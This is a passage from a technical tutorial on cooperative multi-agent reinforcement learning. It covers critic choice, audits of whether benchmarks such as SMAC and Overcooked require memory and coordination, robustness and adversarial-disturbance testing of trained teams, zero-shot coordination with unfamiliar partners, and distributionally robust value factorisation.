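For an unfamiliar task, Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that takes both the joint history and the state as input by default. Individual critics are the better starting point if there is no simulator or if the team is large, because their inputs do not grow with the number of agents. A state critic is reasonable only if agents can act well on their latest observation, so it is a poor choice for any task where agents must first gather information.

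A designer using value factorisation can leave the state in QMIX's mixing network, but should also train a version that receives zeros instead, and tune both. If the two perform equally well, the state adds nothing. With QPLEX, the weights should receive the joint history as well as the state if the task depends on what the agents have observed. With MAPPO, the designer should check the code, because implementations differ in whether the critic receives the state, the history or both.

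The clearest warning sign is a team that never gathers information, such as Dec-Tiger agents that open a door without listening. The designer can hold the state fixed and check whether the critic's value changes after an informative observation. If it doesn't, the critic either doesn't receive the history or hasn't learned to use it. If the value changes but the agents still don't listen, variance may be the cause, and individual critics are worth trying. Large differences between training runs also suggest variance.

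Ignoring information can also be the best policy, as in the earlier example with two rescuers. So before changing the critic, the designer should solve a small version of the task exactly and check whether the best team gathers information at all.

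## Checking that a benchmark needs memory and coordination

A benchmark can meet the definition of a Dec-POMDP and still require neither memory nor coordination. For example, every episode may start the same way, or each agent's latest observation may be enough for it to choose the right action. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a method would work on a task like Dec-Tiger.

### The common test suites

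Most papers on cooperative learning draw their tasks from a few suites.

| Suite | The team's task | What an agent cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Win a fixed StarCraft battle, with one agent per unit | Anything beyond its unit's sight range |
| SMACv2 | Win battles with random units and starting positions | Anything beyond its unit's sight range |
| Hanabi | Play 25 cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints | Its own cards |
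| Overcooked | Cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen | Nothing |
| OvercookedV2 | Cook the recipe currently on order | Anything beyond a set radius, which may include the recipe |
| Particle environments | Move simple particles to landmarks | Depends on the task, for example which landmark is the goal |
| MABrax | Move a simulated robot forward, with each agent controlling some of its joints | The state of distant joints |

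SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, now often stands in for both SMAC and SMACv2.

### Winning StarCraft battles blind

If every episode starts in the same state and nothing in the environment is random, some optimal joint policy is a fixed list of actions for each agent. The agents then don't need their observations, even if those observations leave out much of the state. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how close SMAC comes to this case. They compared agents trained to see only their own identity number and the time step with agents that also had the usual observations.

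In at least four battles, including the one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, MAPPO's blind team did as well as its sighted team. QMIX's 97% win rate in that battle therefore does not prove that its agents used what they saw. In other battles, such as 27 Marines against 30, MAPPO's blind team did much worse than its sighted team but still won often. MAPPO's blind team learned nothing with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, though a blind QMIX team did well there. In 10 of the 14 battles, at least one of the two methods learned a good blind policy. Adding noise to the observations could not hurt a blind team, so the team would look perfectly robust in such a test.

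Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict a trained QMIX team's joint action-values from the time step alone. The error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode. This is weaker evidence than the win rates. A single action often changes the expected total reward by only a few per cent, so the values can be easy to predict even if the choice between actions depends on what the agents see.

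Randomness makes observations necessary, but a benchmark also needs what Ellis and colleagues call meaningful partial observability. One agent must see something that matters for a teammate's action and that the teammate can't see or work out. Dec-Tiger meets this condition, since the sound each agent hears would help the other choose a door. SMAC mostly doesn't, because units see further than they can shoot and usually start close to the enemy.

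SMACv2 randomises the units and their starting positions and gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range. The blind team failed on every SMACv2 map. In a harder variant, only the first agent to see an enemy is guaranteed to see it afterwards. QMIX and MAPPO struggled to win when no teammate could see that enemy, but came close to solving some battles when all of them could. Part of this difference may be unavoidable, since even the best decentralised team might do worse when its members see less.

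### An audit of 37 scenarios

A task can require agents to use their observations without requiring them to remember past ones. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested separately for memory and coordination in 37 scenarios from all these suites. They trained agents with independent PPO and with MAPPO, each with and without recurrent memory, using 10 random seeds per version. In the original Overcooked they used only independent PPO, because MAPPO's central critic adds nothing when every agent sees everything.

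The memory–reactive gap is the difference in average return J between matched runs:

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

A gain counted only if a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p < 0.05. This test ranks the paired differences by absolute size and checks whether the ranks of the positive differences add up to significantly more than those of the negative ones.

The other measures use mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known, and Ent(Y | Z) is the uncertainty before learning X. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction of that uncertainty that X removes, from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, a_i is agent i's action, o_i its latest observation, and h_i its history before that observation.

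History–action relevance is the share of uncertainty about an agent's action that its past explains, beyond what its latest observation explains:

I(h_i; a_i | o_i) / Ent(a_i | o_i)

Private information flow is the share of uncertainty about agent j's action that agent i's information explains, beyond everything agent j knows itself:

I(h_i, o_i; a_j | h_j, o_j) / Ent(a_j | h_j, o_j)

Same-step action coupling measures how far one agent's action reveals another's at the same moment, given what both currently see:

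I(a_i; a_j | o_i, o_j) / Ent(a_j | o_i, o_j)

Suppose two robots with no useful observations both go left on odd steps and right on even ones. Each robot's action completely reveals the other's, so the coupling is 1.

Directed influence over time measures how much agent i's past helps to predict agent j's next action, given agent j's own past:

Σ_t I(h_i; a_j | h_j) / Σ_t Ent(a_j | h_j)

This formula leaves out agent j's latest observation, so a message that has just reached agent j counts as influence. The alternating robots score 0 because each robot's next action is predictable from its own past.

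Estimates from a limited number of episodes can be above zero even when the quantities are unrelated. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated every measure. A scenario passed a test if any agent, in any version of the training, scored above the average for the shuffled data. To pass the memory test, its return also had to increase significantly.

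### What the audit found

The table shows how many scenarios passed each test.

| Suite | Scenarios | Gain from memory | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original battles | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 battles | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
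| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

History–action relevance was above its baseline in all 37 scenarios, so the results of the memory test depended only on returns. Only the particle suite passed every test in every scenario.

In the three particle tasks, the information available to agents shapes their behaviour. In one, a speaker that can't move sees the goal and guides a listener through a narrow message channel. This task had the largest gain from memory and the strongest influence over time. In another, agents must spread out over different landmarks without messages. This task had the highest history–action relevance and private information flow. In the third, two agents can tell each other their goals at every step through a wide channel, and they relied least on their histories.

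Memory helped in all nine of the original StarCraft battles, even though fixed sequences of actions do well in many of them. This is possibly because a recurrent network can count steps and so follow a fixed sequence, which a memoryless network without a clock cannot do. A gain from memory therefore doesn't prove that agents use their past to infer what they can't see.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed *OvercookedV2*, the second version of Overcooked, to hide information from some agents. The share of layouts with private information flow rose from 1 in 5 in the first version to 9 in 11 in the second, which Tessera and colleagues regard as support for their measure of private information.

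Gessler and colleagues support the redesign with tests that do not estimate information. They trained ten pairs of agents separately and then mixed agents from different pairs. In Coordination Ring, one of the original layouts, mixing lowered the average score from 214 to 96. But when they trained new pairs from starting points that included situations from mixed games, the mixed score rose to 198. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar situations, and little from incompatible agreements between partners.

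In a new layout where only one agent can see the recipe, agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with partners from other pairs. The extra starting states raised the second score only to −17. The agents had invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter, that new partners didn't understand. The second version therefore makes agents pass information to each other.

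### What the measures mean in Dec-Tiger

Dec-Tiger is small enough that the audit's information measures can be calculated exactly. The table gives their values at the last step of the best three-step policy, when each agent opens a door only if the two sounds it has heard agree.

| Measure | Information, in bits | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| History–action relevance | 0.82 | 100% |
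| Private information flow | 0 | None left to explain |
| Same-step action coupling | 0.05 | 7% |
| Directed influence over time | 0.07 | 9% |

The 100% is what one would hope for, because an agent that knows only its latest sound can't tell whether to open a door or listen. The zero is more surprising, since each agent's private sounds would be valuable to its partner, but it follows from the model. An agent in a Dec-POMDP acts only on its own history and any random choices it makes for itself, so its partner's information can't improve a prediction of its actions that already uses this whole history. The exact private information flow is therefore zero in every team whose agents act separately, including all the teams in the audit.

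History–action relevance should likewise be zero for agents without memory. Yet in the original Overcooked, the audit's estimates for memoryless agents range from 0.10 to 0.17, similar to the 0.08 to 0.19 for agents with memory. In a MABrax task with a four-legged robot, the estimate for independent PPO was 0.46 without memory and 0.02 with it. The positive values for memoryless agents must come from estimation error, because the method compares similar data points and can't fully account for detailed observations. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct this error, because it also breaks the link between each action and the latest observation.

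Influence over time has a different problem. The 9% in Dec-Tiger is similar to many of the audit's estimates, even though listening changes nothing and so neither agent influences the other. The first sound the partner hears is evidence about where the tiger is, so it helps predict what the agent will hear next and therefore what it will do. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation.

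The pass rule is also lenient, because a scenario passed if any agent's estimate exceeded the average of its shuffled versions. An estimate with no real signal has about an even chance of doing that. The researchers wanted to call a property absent only if no agent showed it. Even so, Hanabi failed the test for private information, although its rules ensure that every player sees cards that matter to someone else. The counts of 26, 24 and 30 are best read as rough descriptions of how the trained agents behaved, while the count of 16 is more reliable because it is based on returns.

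### A missing gain may mean a weak learner

Memory produced no significant gain in the other 21 scenarios. Five of these are the original Overcooked layouts, where memory can't help because the agents see the whole state. The remaining 16 are harder to interpret. An agent with memory can always ignore it, so the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best one without. Yet in nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, the median difference in return favoured the memoryless agents. Training evidently failed to find the best policies with memory in those nine, so these results don't show whether the layouts need memory.

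The same kind of learner can use memory when a task requires it. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), the same research group rewarded four agents for predicting each other's actions. Agents that trained together scored about 9 to 10, even if they were blind, because they settled into fixed patterns. Scores fell below 5 when agents with fixed programs replaced two of the four. The researchers then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners' actions, memoryless agents did worse, and blind agents failed.

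In Hanabi, the measured benefit of memory depends heavily on the learner. In the audit, memory added 0.28 points out of a possible 25, which was not significant. Fan and Farina (2026), in *Field-Time Transformers*, used a network that keeps a separate record for each colour and rank of card and can look back over each record's past. It learned faster and scored higher than a memoryless version with the same size and computing requirements. It played a perfect two-player game 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for a standard recurrent network with similar computing requirements. Its average scores, from 24.78 to 24.96 depending on the number of players, are the highest published for Hanabi.

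Even the memoryless version beat the standard recurrent networks, because its observations recorded everything the hints had revealed about the cards. They left out only the order of past hints and plays. The observations in the 2025 study likewise included the entire discard pile. An observation that summarises the past greatly reduces the need for memory, so results for "Hanabi" depend on how the experimenters encoded the game.

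Molinghen and colleagues check whether a task requires cooperation without training any agents, because a low measure of cooperation may mean either that the task didn't require it or that the agents didn't learn it. They write the rules of their laser grid worlds as a logical formula and have a solver search for a successful plan in which no agent helps another. If no such plan exists within the time limit, every successful team must cooperate. The method needs exact rules and a fairly small world, so it would be hard to apply to StarCraft.

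Some designers now check for dependence between agents before releasing a benchmark. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) introduces ALEM, a world where agents explore, trade and build together. Its designers used information measures to check that the coordination tasks make agents depend on each other and don't just make the game harder for each agent separately.

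### Scoring how the team coordinates

Even if a task requires coordination, the return may not show how well a team coordinates. Cardei and colleagues propose also reporting measures of how the team works together. A designer identifies the moments when agents' choices affect each other, picks events to count at those moments, and then interprets the counts alongside the return. The counts should cover interference between agents, completion of shared tasks, division of work, and wasted effort.

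In their job-allocation problem, the researchers counted clashes over jobs and the turns that agents lost as a result. They made 276 comparisons between pairs of methods, and in 121 of them the average returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of those, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other.

The penalty for clashes reduced their rate by 22.4% for one method, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning, and changed the task return by less than 0.4% in each case. These clashes were nearly harmless if the reward includes everything the designer cares about, but they matter more if it leaves something out, such as wear on the robots.

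Process measures can mislead when read without a measure of task performance. In a warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's team had to cancel only 0.16% of its movements because other robots were in the way, compared with 2.27% for independent PPO's team. But MAPPO's team made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while independent PPO's made 2.71.

### Auditing a task

A designer can check a new task in six steps, starting with the cheapest:

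1. **Solve a small version exactly.** Compare the best policies for agents that react only to the time and their latest observation, for agents that use their whole histories, and for a team that pools its observations. In three-step Dec-Tiger these are worth −6, 5.19 and 13.02, so memory is worth about 11 points and sharing about 8.
2. **Train a blind team.** Give the agents only the time step and their identity numbers. If they do nearly as well as sighted agents, the task needs more randomness before any other result means much.
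3. **Compare agents with and without memory.** Tune both separately, use at least ten seeds, and give the memoryless agents a clock so that counting steps doesn't look like remembering. If memory adds nothing, check whether the observations already summarise the past, and try a stronger network before concluding that the task doesn't need it.
4. **Change who knows what.** Let agents share their observations, then hide facts that only one of them can see, and retrain each time. A change in return is more direct evidence that private information matters than an estimate of information flow.
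5. **Calibrate any information measures.** Run them on memoryless agents, whose history–action relevance should be zero. Estimates for other agents mean little unless they are clearly higher.
6. **Count coordination events.** Log clashes, failed joint actions and idle time together with the return, and repeat the counts with more agents if the team may grow.

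## Testing a trained team under disturbance

A benchmark score measures how well a team performs in the environment where it trained, with its original members. In use, sensors can wear out, motors can stick, the real environment can differ slightly from the simulator, and someone can replace a robot with another maker's model. Testers measure the effects of such changes by keeping the trained policies fixed and changing one part of the task at a time.

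### Where each disturbance enters the model

| Disturbance | What changes | In Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The observation function O | One agent hears less accurately |
| Faulty or hostile agent | The executed action | An agent chooses to listen but opens a door |
| Model error | The transition function T, and sometimes R or b₀ | The tiger sometimes changes doors between steps |
| Unfamiliar teammate | The joint policy | The partner opens a door after a single sound |

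Let f(õ | o) be the probability that the agents receive õ when working sensors would have delivered o. The disturbed observation function is then

Õ(õ | a, s′) = Σ_o f(õ | o) · O(o | a, s′)

Similarly, let ν(ã | s, a) be the probability that the team executes ã after choosing a. The disturbed transition function is

T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã ν(ã | s, a) · T(s′ | s, ã)

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Dec-POMDP with both kinds of disturbance is equivalent to another Dec-POMDP without them. The second model's state includes the executed joint action, so the reward can depend on what the agents actually did. (The paper's printed transition formula uses the chosen action where it needs the executed one.) The tester can therefore compute a policy's value under disturbance with the same recursion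 as before. This works if the disturbance follows a fixed rule based on the current state, actions and observations. If an attacker remembers earlier steps, the state must include its memory too.

Replacing a teammate with an unfamiliar one does not change any part of the Dec-POMDP tuple. The value changes because the team now follows a different joint policy, which nobody trained as a whole.

### One agent with worse hearing

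Suppose the second agent's hearing accuracy in Dec-Tiger falls from 0.85 to 0.75, and both agents keep following the best three-step policy. The second agent now hears the tiger on the correct side both times with probability 0.5625 instead of 0.7225, and on the wrong side both times with probability 0.0625 instead of 0.0225. The table again assumes that the tiger is on the left.

| What the agents do at step 3 | Reward | Probability before | Probability after | Change in value |
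|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both open right | 20 | 0.5220 | 0.4064 | −2.31 |
| One opens right, the other listens | 9 | 0.3685 | 0.4144 | +0.41 |
| Both listen | −2 | 0.0650 | 0.0956 | −0.06 |
| They open different doors | −100 | 0.0325 | 0.0578 | −2.53 |
| One opens left, the other listens | −101 | 0.0115 | 0.0244 | −1.30 |
| Both open left | −50 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | −0.05 |

The value of the last step falls from 9.19 to 3.35, which lowers the value of the whole policy from 5.19 to −0.65. The policy is still better than listening at every step, which earns −6.

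Most of the loss comes from the worse hearing, so better planning would recover little of it. If the agents knew about the fault, the second agent could listen at all three steps while the first kept its policy. The team would then score −0.28, recovering only 0.37 of the 5.84 it lost.

### Averages, worst cases and recovery

The disturbances a team should withstand form its uncertainty set, U. If V_u(π) is the value of joint policy π under disturbance u, and p(u) is the probability of that disturbance, two common summaries are

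average case = Σ_u p(u) · V_u(π)

worst case = min_{u ∈ U} V_u(π)

When the second agent's accuracy is 0.85, 0.80 or 0.75, the team's value is 5.19, 2.50 or −0.65, respectively. If the three accuracies are equally likely, the average is 2.35. The worst case is −0.65. The tester has to defend the probabilities used for the average and the range of disturbances used for the worst case. Adding an accuracy of 0.70, for example, would lower the worst case to −4.26.

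In a large task, testers cannot check every disturbance, so they search for a damaging one, which is called an attack. The worst case is at least as bad as the most damaging result found, but it may be much worse, so a team that withstands an attack is not necessarily safe.

A team may also do badly after the disturbance has ended. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "robustness" for the return during a disturbance and "resilience" for the return afterwards. In their example of a city's power grid, robustness is how much of its performance the grid keeps during an earthquake, and resilience is how well it resumes normal operation. With time counted from the end of the disturbance, resilience is

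E_u E_{s_u} [ Σ_{k ≥ 0} γᵏ r_k | s₀ = s_u ]

where s_u is the state in which the disturbance left the team. A team can have one property without the other. For example, it may restart well from unusual states but fail under constant sensor noise.

This formula leaves out the agents' histories, which matter in a Dec-POMDP. Suppose noise drowns out the first sound in Dec-Tiger for the second agent, so that the agent hears "left" or "right" at random. Its hearing then returns to normal. The tiger hasn't moved, so the state is unaffected. But the agent still relies on the useless sound, and the last two steps are worth −1.41 instead of 7.19. Li and colleagues measured resilience by starting a new episode from the disturbed state. If a test like this also clears the agents' memories, it won't measure this loss.

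If the change is permanent, the team may need to learn again, but it must first detect the change. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward halfway through training and tried to detect the change from the team's returns. A statistical test on the raw returns detected it in only one of three runs. Smoothing the returns before testing allowed detection after about 104 episodes, but with nearly 300 false alarms beforehand. Their own method took about 251 episodes and gave about 11 false alarms. A team that no longer receives rewards after training could not use any of these detectors.

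### What 82,620 experiments found

Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams whose agents differ. Their 18 tasks came from four simulated environments: robot hands manipulating objects, swarms of quadrotors, traffic lights, and voltage control in a power grid. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) one at a time, which gave 34 configurations, each with five random seeds.

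Each trained team received 27 scores: one without disturbance, one during each of 13 disturbances, and one after each of them. The total of 82,620 experiments is 5 × 34 × 18 × 27, so an "experiment" is one evaluation, not a separate training run.

Six of the disturbances affect observations and six affect actions. In each group, the researchers used three disturbances: random noise, an attack that does as much harm as possible at the current step, and an attack that learns over time. They applied each one to all agents with a budget of 0.1 and to a single agent with a budget of 0.2. For actions, the budget is the weight of the disturbed policy in a mix with the trained one. The last disturbance changes physical properties such as mass, and its score is the worst of 50 trials.

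Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best ordinary returns also tended to be the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. A designer who expects only slight sensor noise can therefore concentrate on ordinary performance, but a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a team will cope with a severe fault.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. Teams that coped with action noise did not necessarily cope with observation noise, and teams that withstood a small disturbance to every agent could fail when a single agent faced a large one. Li and colleagues call these results "uncorrelated", but their analysis shows only that the correlations were lower. Their significance test for the three kinds of disturbance used 156 values, although 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. The test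 seems to have counted each pair twice, which would overstate the strength of the evidence.

No algorithm was most robust overall. MADDPG did better when actions were unreliable, possibly because it adds noise to its actions throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO did better with unreliable observations.

Several settings mattered more than expected:

| Setting | Effect on return, robustness and resilience | Suggested reason |
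|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for the critic than for the policies | Helped | The critic keeps up as the policies change |
| Leaky ReLU activation in the networks | Helped | Ordinary ReLU units can go silent, then switch on unexpectedly |
| Early stopping | Helped | Robustness keeps changing after the return levels off |
| More exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO | Helped | The agents visit more states |
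| One network shared by all agents | Hurt overall, helped when agents were alike | Agents with different roles cannot specialise |
| GAE, which combines advantage estimates over many steps | Hurt | Sparse, variable rewards magnify errors in the estimates |
| PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets | Hurt | The reward scale was already stable |

With the best settings for each task, the ordinary return rose by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they then reported. Early stopping has the same problem. It keeps the version of the team with the best combined score, so the kept version can't score lower than the final one on that measure.

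The study tested no value-factorisation method, because many of its tasks need continuous actions. Some of its advice concerns GAE and so does not apply to QMIX, which does not use it. QMIX agents normally share one network, but it is not known whether this makes their teams less robust.

### Attacks on cooperative teams

Early attacks usually targeted either what agents see or what they do. In 2020, for example, Jieyu Lin and colleagues altered the observations of particular agents in a cooperative team. In 2022, Jun Guo and colleagues tested several types of disturbance but did not study how the disturbances interact.

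Lee and colleagues give recent results for QMIX. The table shows the percentage of StarCraft battles that ordinary QMIX teams won.

| Battle | No disturbance | Random noise | Attack on observations | Coordinated attack on actions | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines against 3 | 96 | 45 | 76 | 39 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 99 | 61 | 68 | 67 | 6 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots against the same | 98 | 75 | 58 | 39 | 3 |
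| 8 Marines against 8 | 93 | 83 | 76 | 15 | 7 |

The interaction-breaking attack hides teammates from one another and changes actions to reduce the agents' influence on each other. Its effect looks devastating, but the attack is allowed to change a lot. Under the published settings, it can take over every action of one agent in the three smaller battles. A team of three Marines that effectively loses one this way could hardly be expected to beat three opposing Marines.

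A budget needs careful wording because the same random noise can affect each agent less in a larger team. At each step the noise blurs one agent's observation, and 30% of the time it makes one agent act at random. Each agent therefore acts at random 10% of the time in a team of three, but less than 4% of the time in a team of eight. This may be why the larger team held up better.

These results also support Li and colleagues' finding that robustness does not transfer well from one attack to another. In the battle with three Marines on each side, a QMIX team trained against the observation attack won 96% of its games under that attack but 1% under the interaction-breaking attack. A team trained against the coordinated action attack won 83% under that attack but 0% under the interaction-breaking attack.

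*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) tests a combined attack on observations and actions against MADDPG and FACMAC in predator-prey tasks. FACMAC is an actor-critic method whose critic combines individual values through a mixing network. The attack reduced the average return by 0.5% to 9.9% for ordinary teams and by 1.8% to 7.0% for teams with existing defences.

An attack result means little without a comparison with random noise of the same size. The largest drop under attack was from 194.7 to 175.4, for three FACMAC predators, but random noise with the same budget lowered the return to 177.2. Returns varied so much between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 90, that even an average over 2,500 episodes has a standard error of about 1.8. The drop is therefore not due to chance, but the difference between the attack and the noise could be.

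Percentage losses can also mislead. With all three agents under attack, one defended MADDPG team lost 6.9% of its return, while the undefended team lost 5.4%. Guo and colleagues suggest that better training may make a team easier to attack, but the defended team started with a higher return and still earned more under attack (130.7 compared with 127.3).

### Failures without any disturbance

A team may also fail because it starts in a situation it never learned to handle. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for such starting states in teams that use Q-learning. They count an episode as a failure if its return is in the lowest 5% for random starts. The researchers expect the agents to predict similar returns because they share a reward, and run only the episodes where the agents' highest action-values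 differ widely at the start.

In a task where one agent tells another where to go, this filter combined with a search for bad starts found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The filter helped little or not at all in some other tasks, including one where agents collect coins. Disagreement can also be harmless, because agents in a Dec-POMDP receive different observations, which may justify different estimates of the return.

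The filter is unsuitable for VDN and QMIX because their individual utilities need not be expected rewards. A wide gap between two agents' utilities may therefore be no guide to their behaviour.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) uses a simple card game to show how joint training can fail. Two agents score a point if they pick the same card out of five. One pair that trains together may learn to always pick green, while another learns to always pick purple. Both pairs play perfectly, but an agent from the first pair will never match one from the second. Nothing in the task favours either colour, so more training would not help.

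Researchers call the problem of working with such partners zero-shot coordination. The usual test compares self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play with agents from other training runs. For two joint policies π and π′, the cross-play score is

XP(π, π′) = ½ [ V(π₁, π′₂) + V(π′₁, π₂) ]

A new partner can also lead an agent into situations it never encountered in training. This happened in the original Overcooked, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out the same risk.

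One remedy for arbitrary agreements is Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020. During training, it randomly relabels interchangeable features, such as the colours of the cards, separately for each agent, so a rule like "always pick green" stops working. But in the card game this leaves the agents with nothing to agree on, and they match only by chance. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see where its partner is directing its attention and trained both to focus on relevant objects. Separately trained agents then matched 82% of the time. This improvement is available only if the designer can give the agents this extra observation.

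Another approach is to have language models write policies as computer programs, as Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) did in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program, playing it only against its own versions. The finished program then ran without the model. The table shows average returns in three OvercookedV2 kitchens, first with the agents' own partners and then with partners from separate runs of the same method.

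| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-Time Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

In the last kitchen, agents must reach an agreement during the game. The programs did so, and programs written by different models also worked well together. This is a large advance on results from earlier in 2026. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a signalling game in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro chose incompatible meanings for a light.

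The programs may work together partly because the models learned similar expectations about sensible behaviour from similar text. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people also rely on shared understanding. Memory of the benchmark probably doesn't explain all of the cooperation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in the test, and the programs also worked together in two kitchens the researchers designed. A partner trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would not share these expectations, so pairing the programs with one remains a separate test.

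In two-player Hanabi, the programs scored about 20 to 22 with their own partners, while trained networks scored over 24. The programs played better with a bot that follows human conventions when the model writing them had read a description of those conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 20.3 with the bot in that case and 14.9 without instructions. Networks trained partly to imitate such programs scored about 24 with their own partners and up to 22.0 with the bot.

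### A test protocol

The designer should first check that the team uses its observations, because a team that ignores them will pass every sensor test. The designer can then freeze the policies and run four groups of tests.

| Disturbance | Agents affected | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations, then a dead sensor | Each agent alone, then all together | Expected noise, then two and four times as much |
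| Random actions, then an agent that stops | Each agent alone, then all together for random actions | 5%, 10% and 20% of steps |
| Changed dynamics | The whole task | The ends of the plausible range for each property, alone and combined |
| New partners | One agent replaced at a time | Partners from other runs, then from other methods |

These levels are starting points, and testers who know how the real equipment behaves should use that knowledge instead. The budget should specify the disturbance to each agent as well as the team's total, because the split affects the result. In Dec-Tiger, lowering both agents' accuracy by 0.05 leaves a value of −0.11, while lowering one agent's by 0.10 leaves −0.65. Testers should also compare each attack with random noise that affects the same agents in the same way and by the same amount.

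To test recovery, the designer should end the disturbance partway through an episode and let the agents keep their memories. The designer should then compare the return from that point on with the return over the same steps in an undisturbed episode.

The number of episodes matters because rare disasters dominate many returns. With 100 episodes in each condition, the standard error of the measured drop in Dec-Tiger would be about 4.0, which could easily hide a true drop of 5.84. With 1,000 episodes, it would be about 1.3. But more episodes do not make up for too few training runs, since each run may produce a different team.

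This is especially true of cross-play, where pairs from different runs may work well or fail completely. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) recommends using each run in only one pairing when estimating uncertainty, so that a few weak runs do not affect many of the scores. It also reports that pairing different implementations of Other-Play gave almost the same result as pairing runs of one implementation (4.85 versus 4.89). These tests covered only one game, so partners from other methods are still worth including. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls testing with such partners held-out cross-play.

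The report should give the undisturbed return, the average and worst returns at each disturbance level, the return after recovery, and the self-play and cross-play scores, all in the task's own units. It should also give the share of episodes that fall below a failure threshold fixed in advance. If the designer uses some disturbances to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the final scores should come from other disturbances.

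## Training the team for the worst case

Ordinary training maximises the team's expected reward in one environment. Robust training looks for the joint policy whose worst result over an uncertainty set U is as good as possible:

max_π min_{u ∈ U} V_u(π)

The two aims can lead to different policies. Suppose the second agent's hearing accuracy in three-step Dec-Tiger may be 0.85, 0.80 or 0.75. The table compares the usual best policy with a cautious one, in which the second agent always listens and only the first may open a door.

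| Second agent's accuracy | Usual policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.19 | −0.28 |
| 0.80 | 2.50 | −0.28 |
| 0.75 | −0.65 | −0.28 |

The cautious policy improves the worst case by 0.37 but does 5.47 worse than the usual policy if the hearing is normal. If hearing accuracy could not fall below 0.80, the usual policy would also have the better worst case. The choice of uncertainty set can therefore matter more than the training method.

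### A set of models around the simulator

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) applies this objective to VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. It starts from a nominal model, usually the simulator, which gives the probability P⁰(h′ | h, a) of each next joint history. The uncertainty set contains every model within a chosen distance ρ of the nominal model.

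The set is rectangular, which means that the environment may choose the worst probabilities separately for each joint history and joint action. A robot's wheels might slip after one sequence of moves and grip after another. This is more pessimistic than assuming an unknown but constant amount of slip, but it lets the algorithm find the worst case one step at a time. The robust Bellman operator adds a minimum over models to the usual update:

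(𝒯Q)(h, a) = R(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ 𝒫(h,a)} E_{h′∼P} [ max_a′ Q(h′, a′) ]

With bounded rewards and γ below 1, repeating this update converges to a unique robust joint action-value.

The theory assumes that the joint observation reveals the state, so it covers Dec-MDPs but not other Dec-POMDPs, such as Dec-Tiger.

### When each agent guards against its own worst case

The agents still have to choose their actions separately. Qu and colleagues therefore extend IGM, the condition that the agents' separate choices form a best joint action, to robust values:

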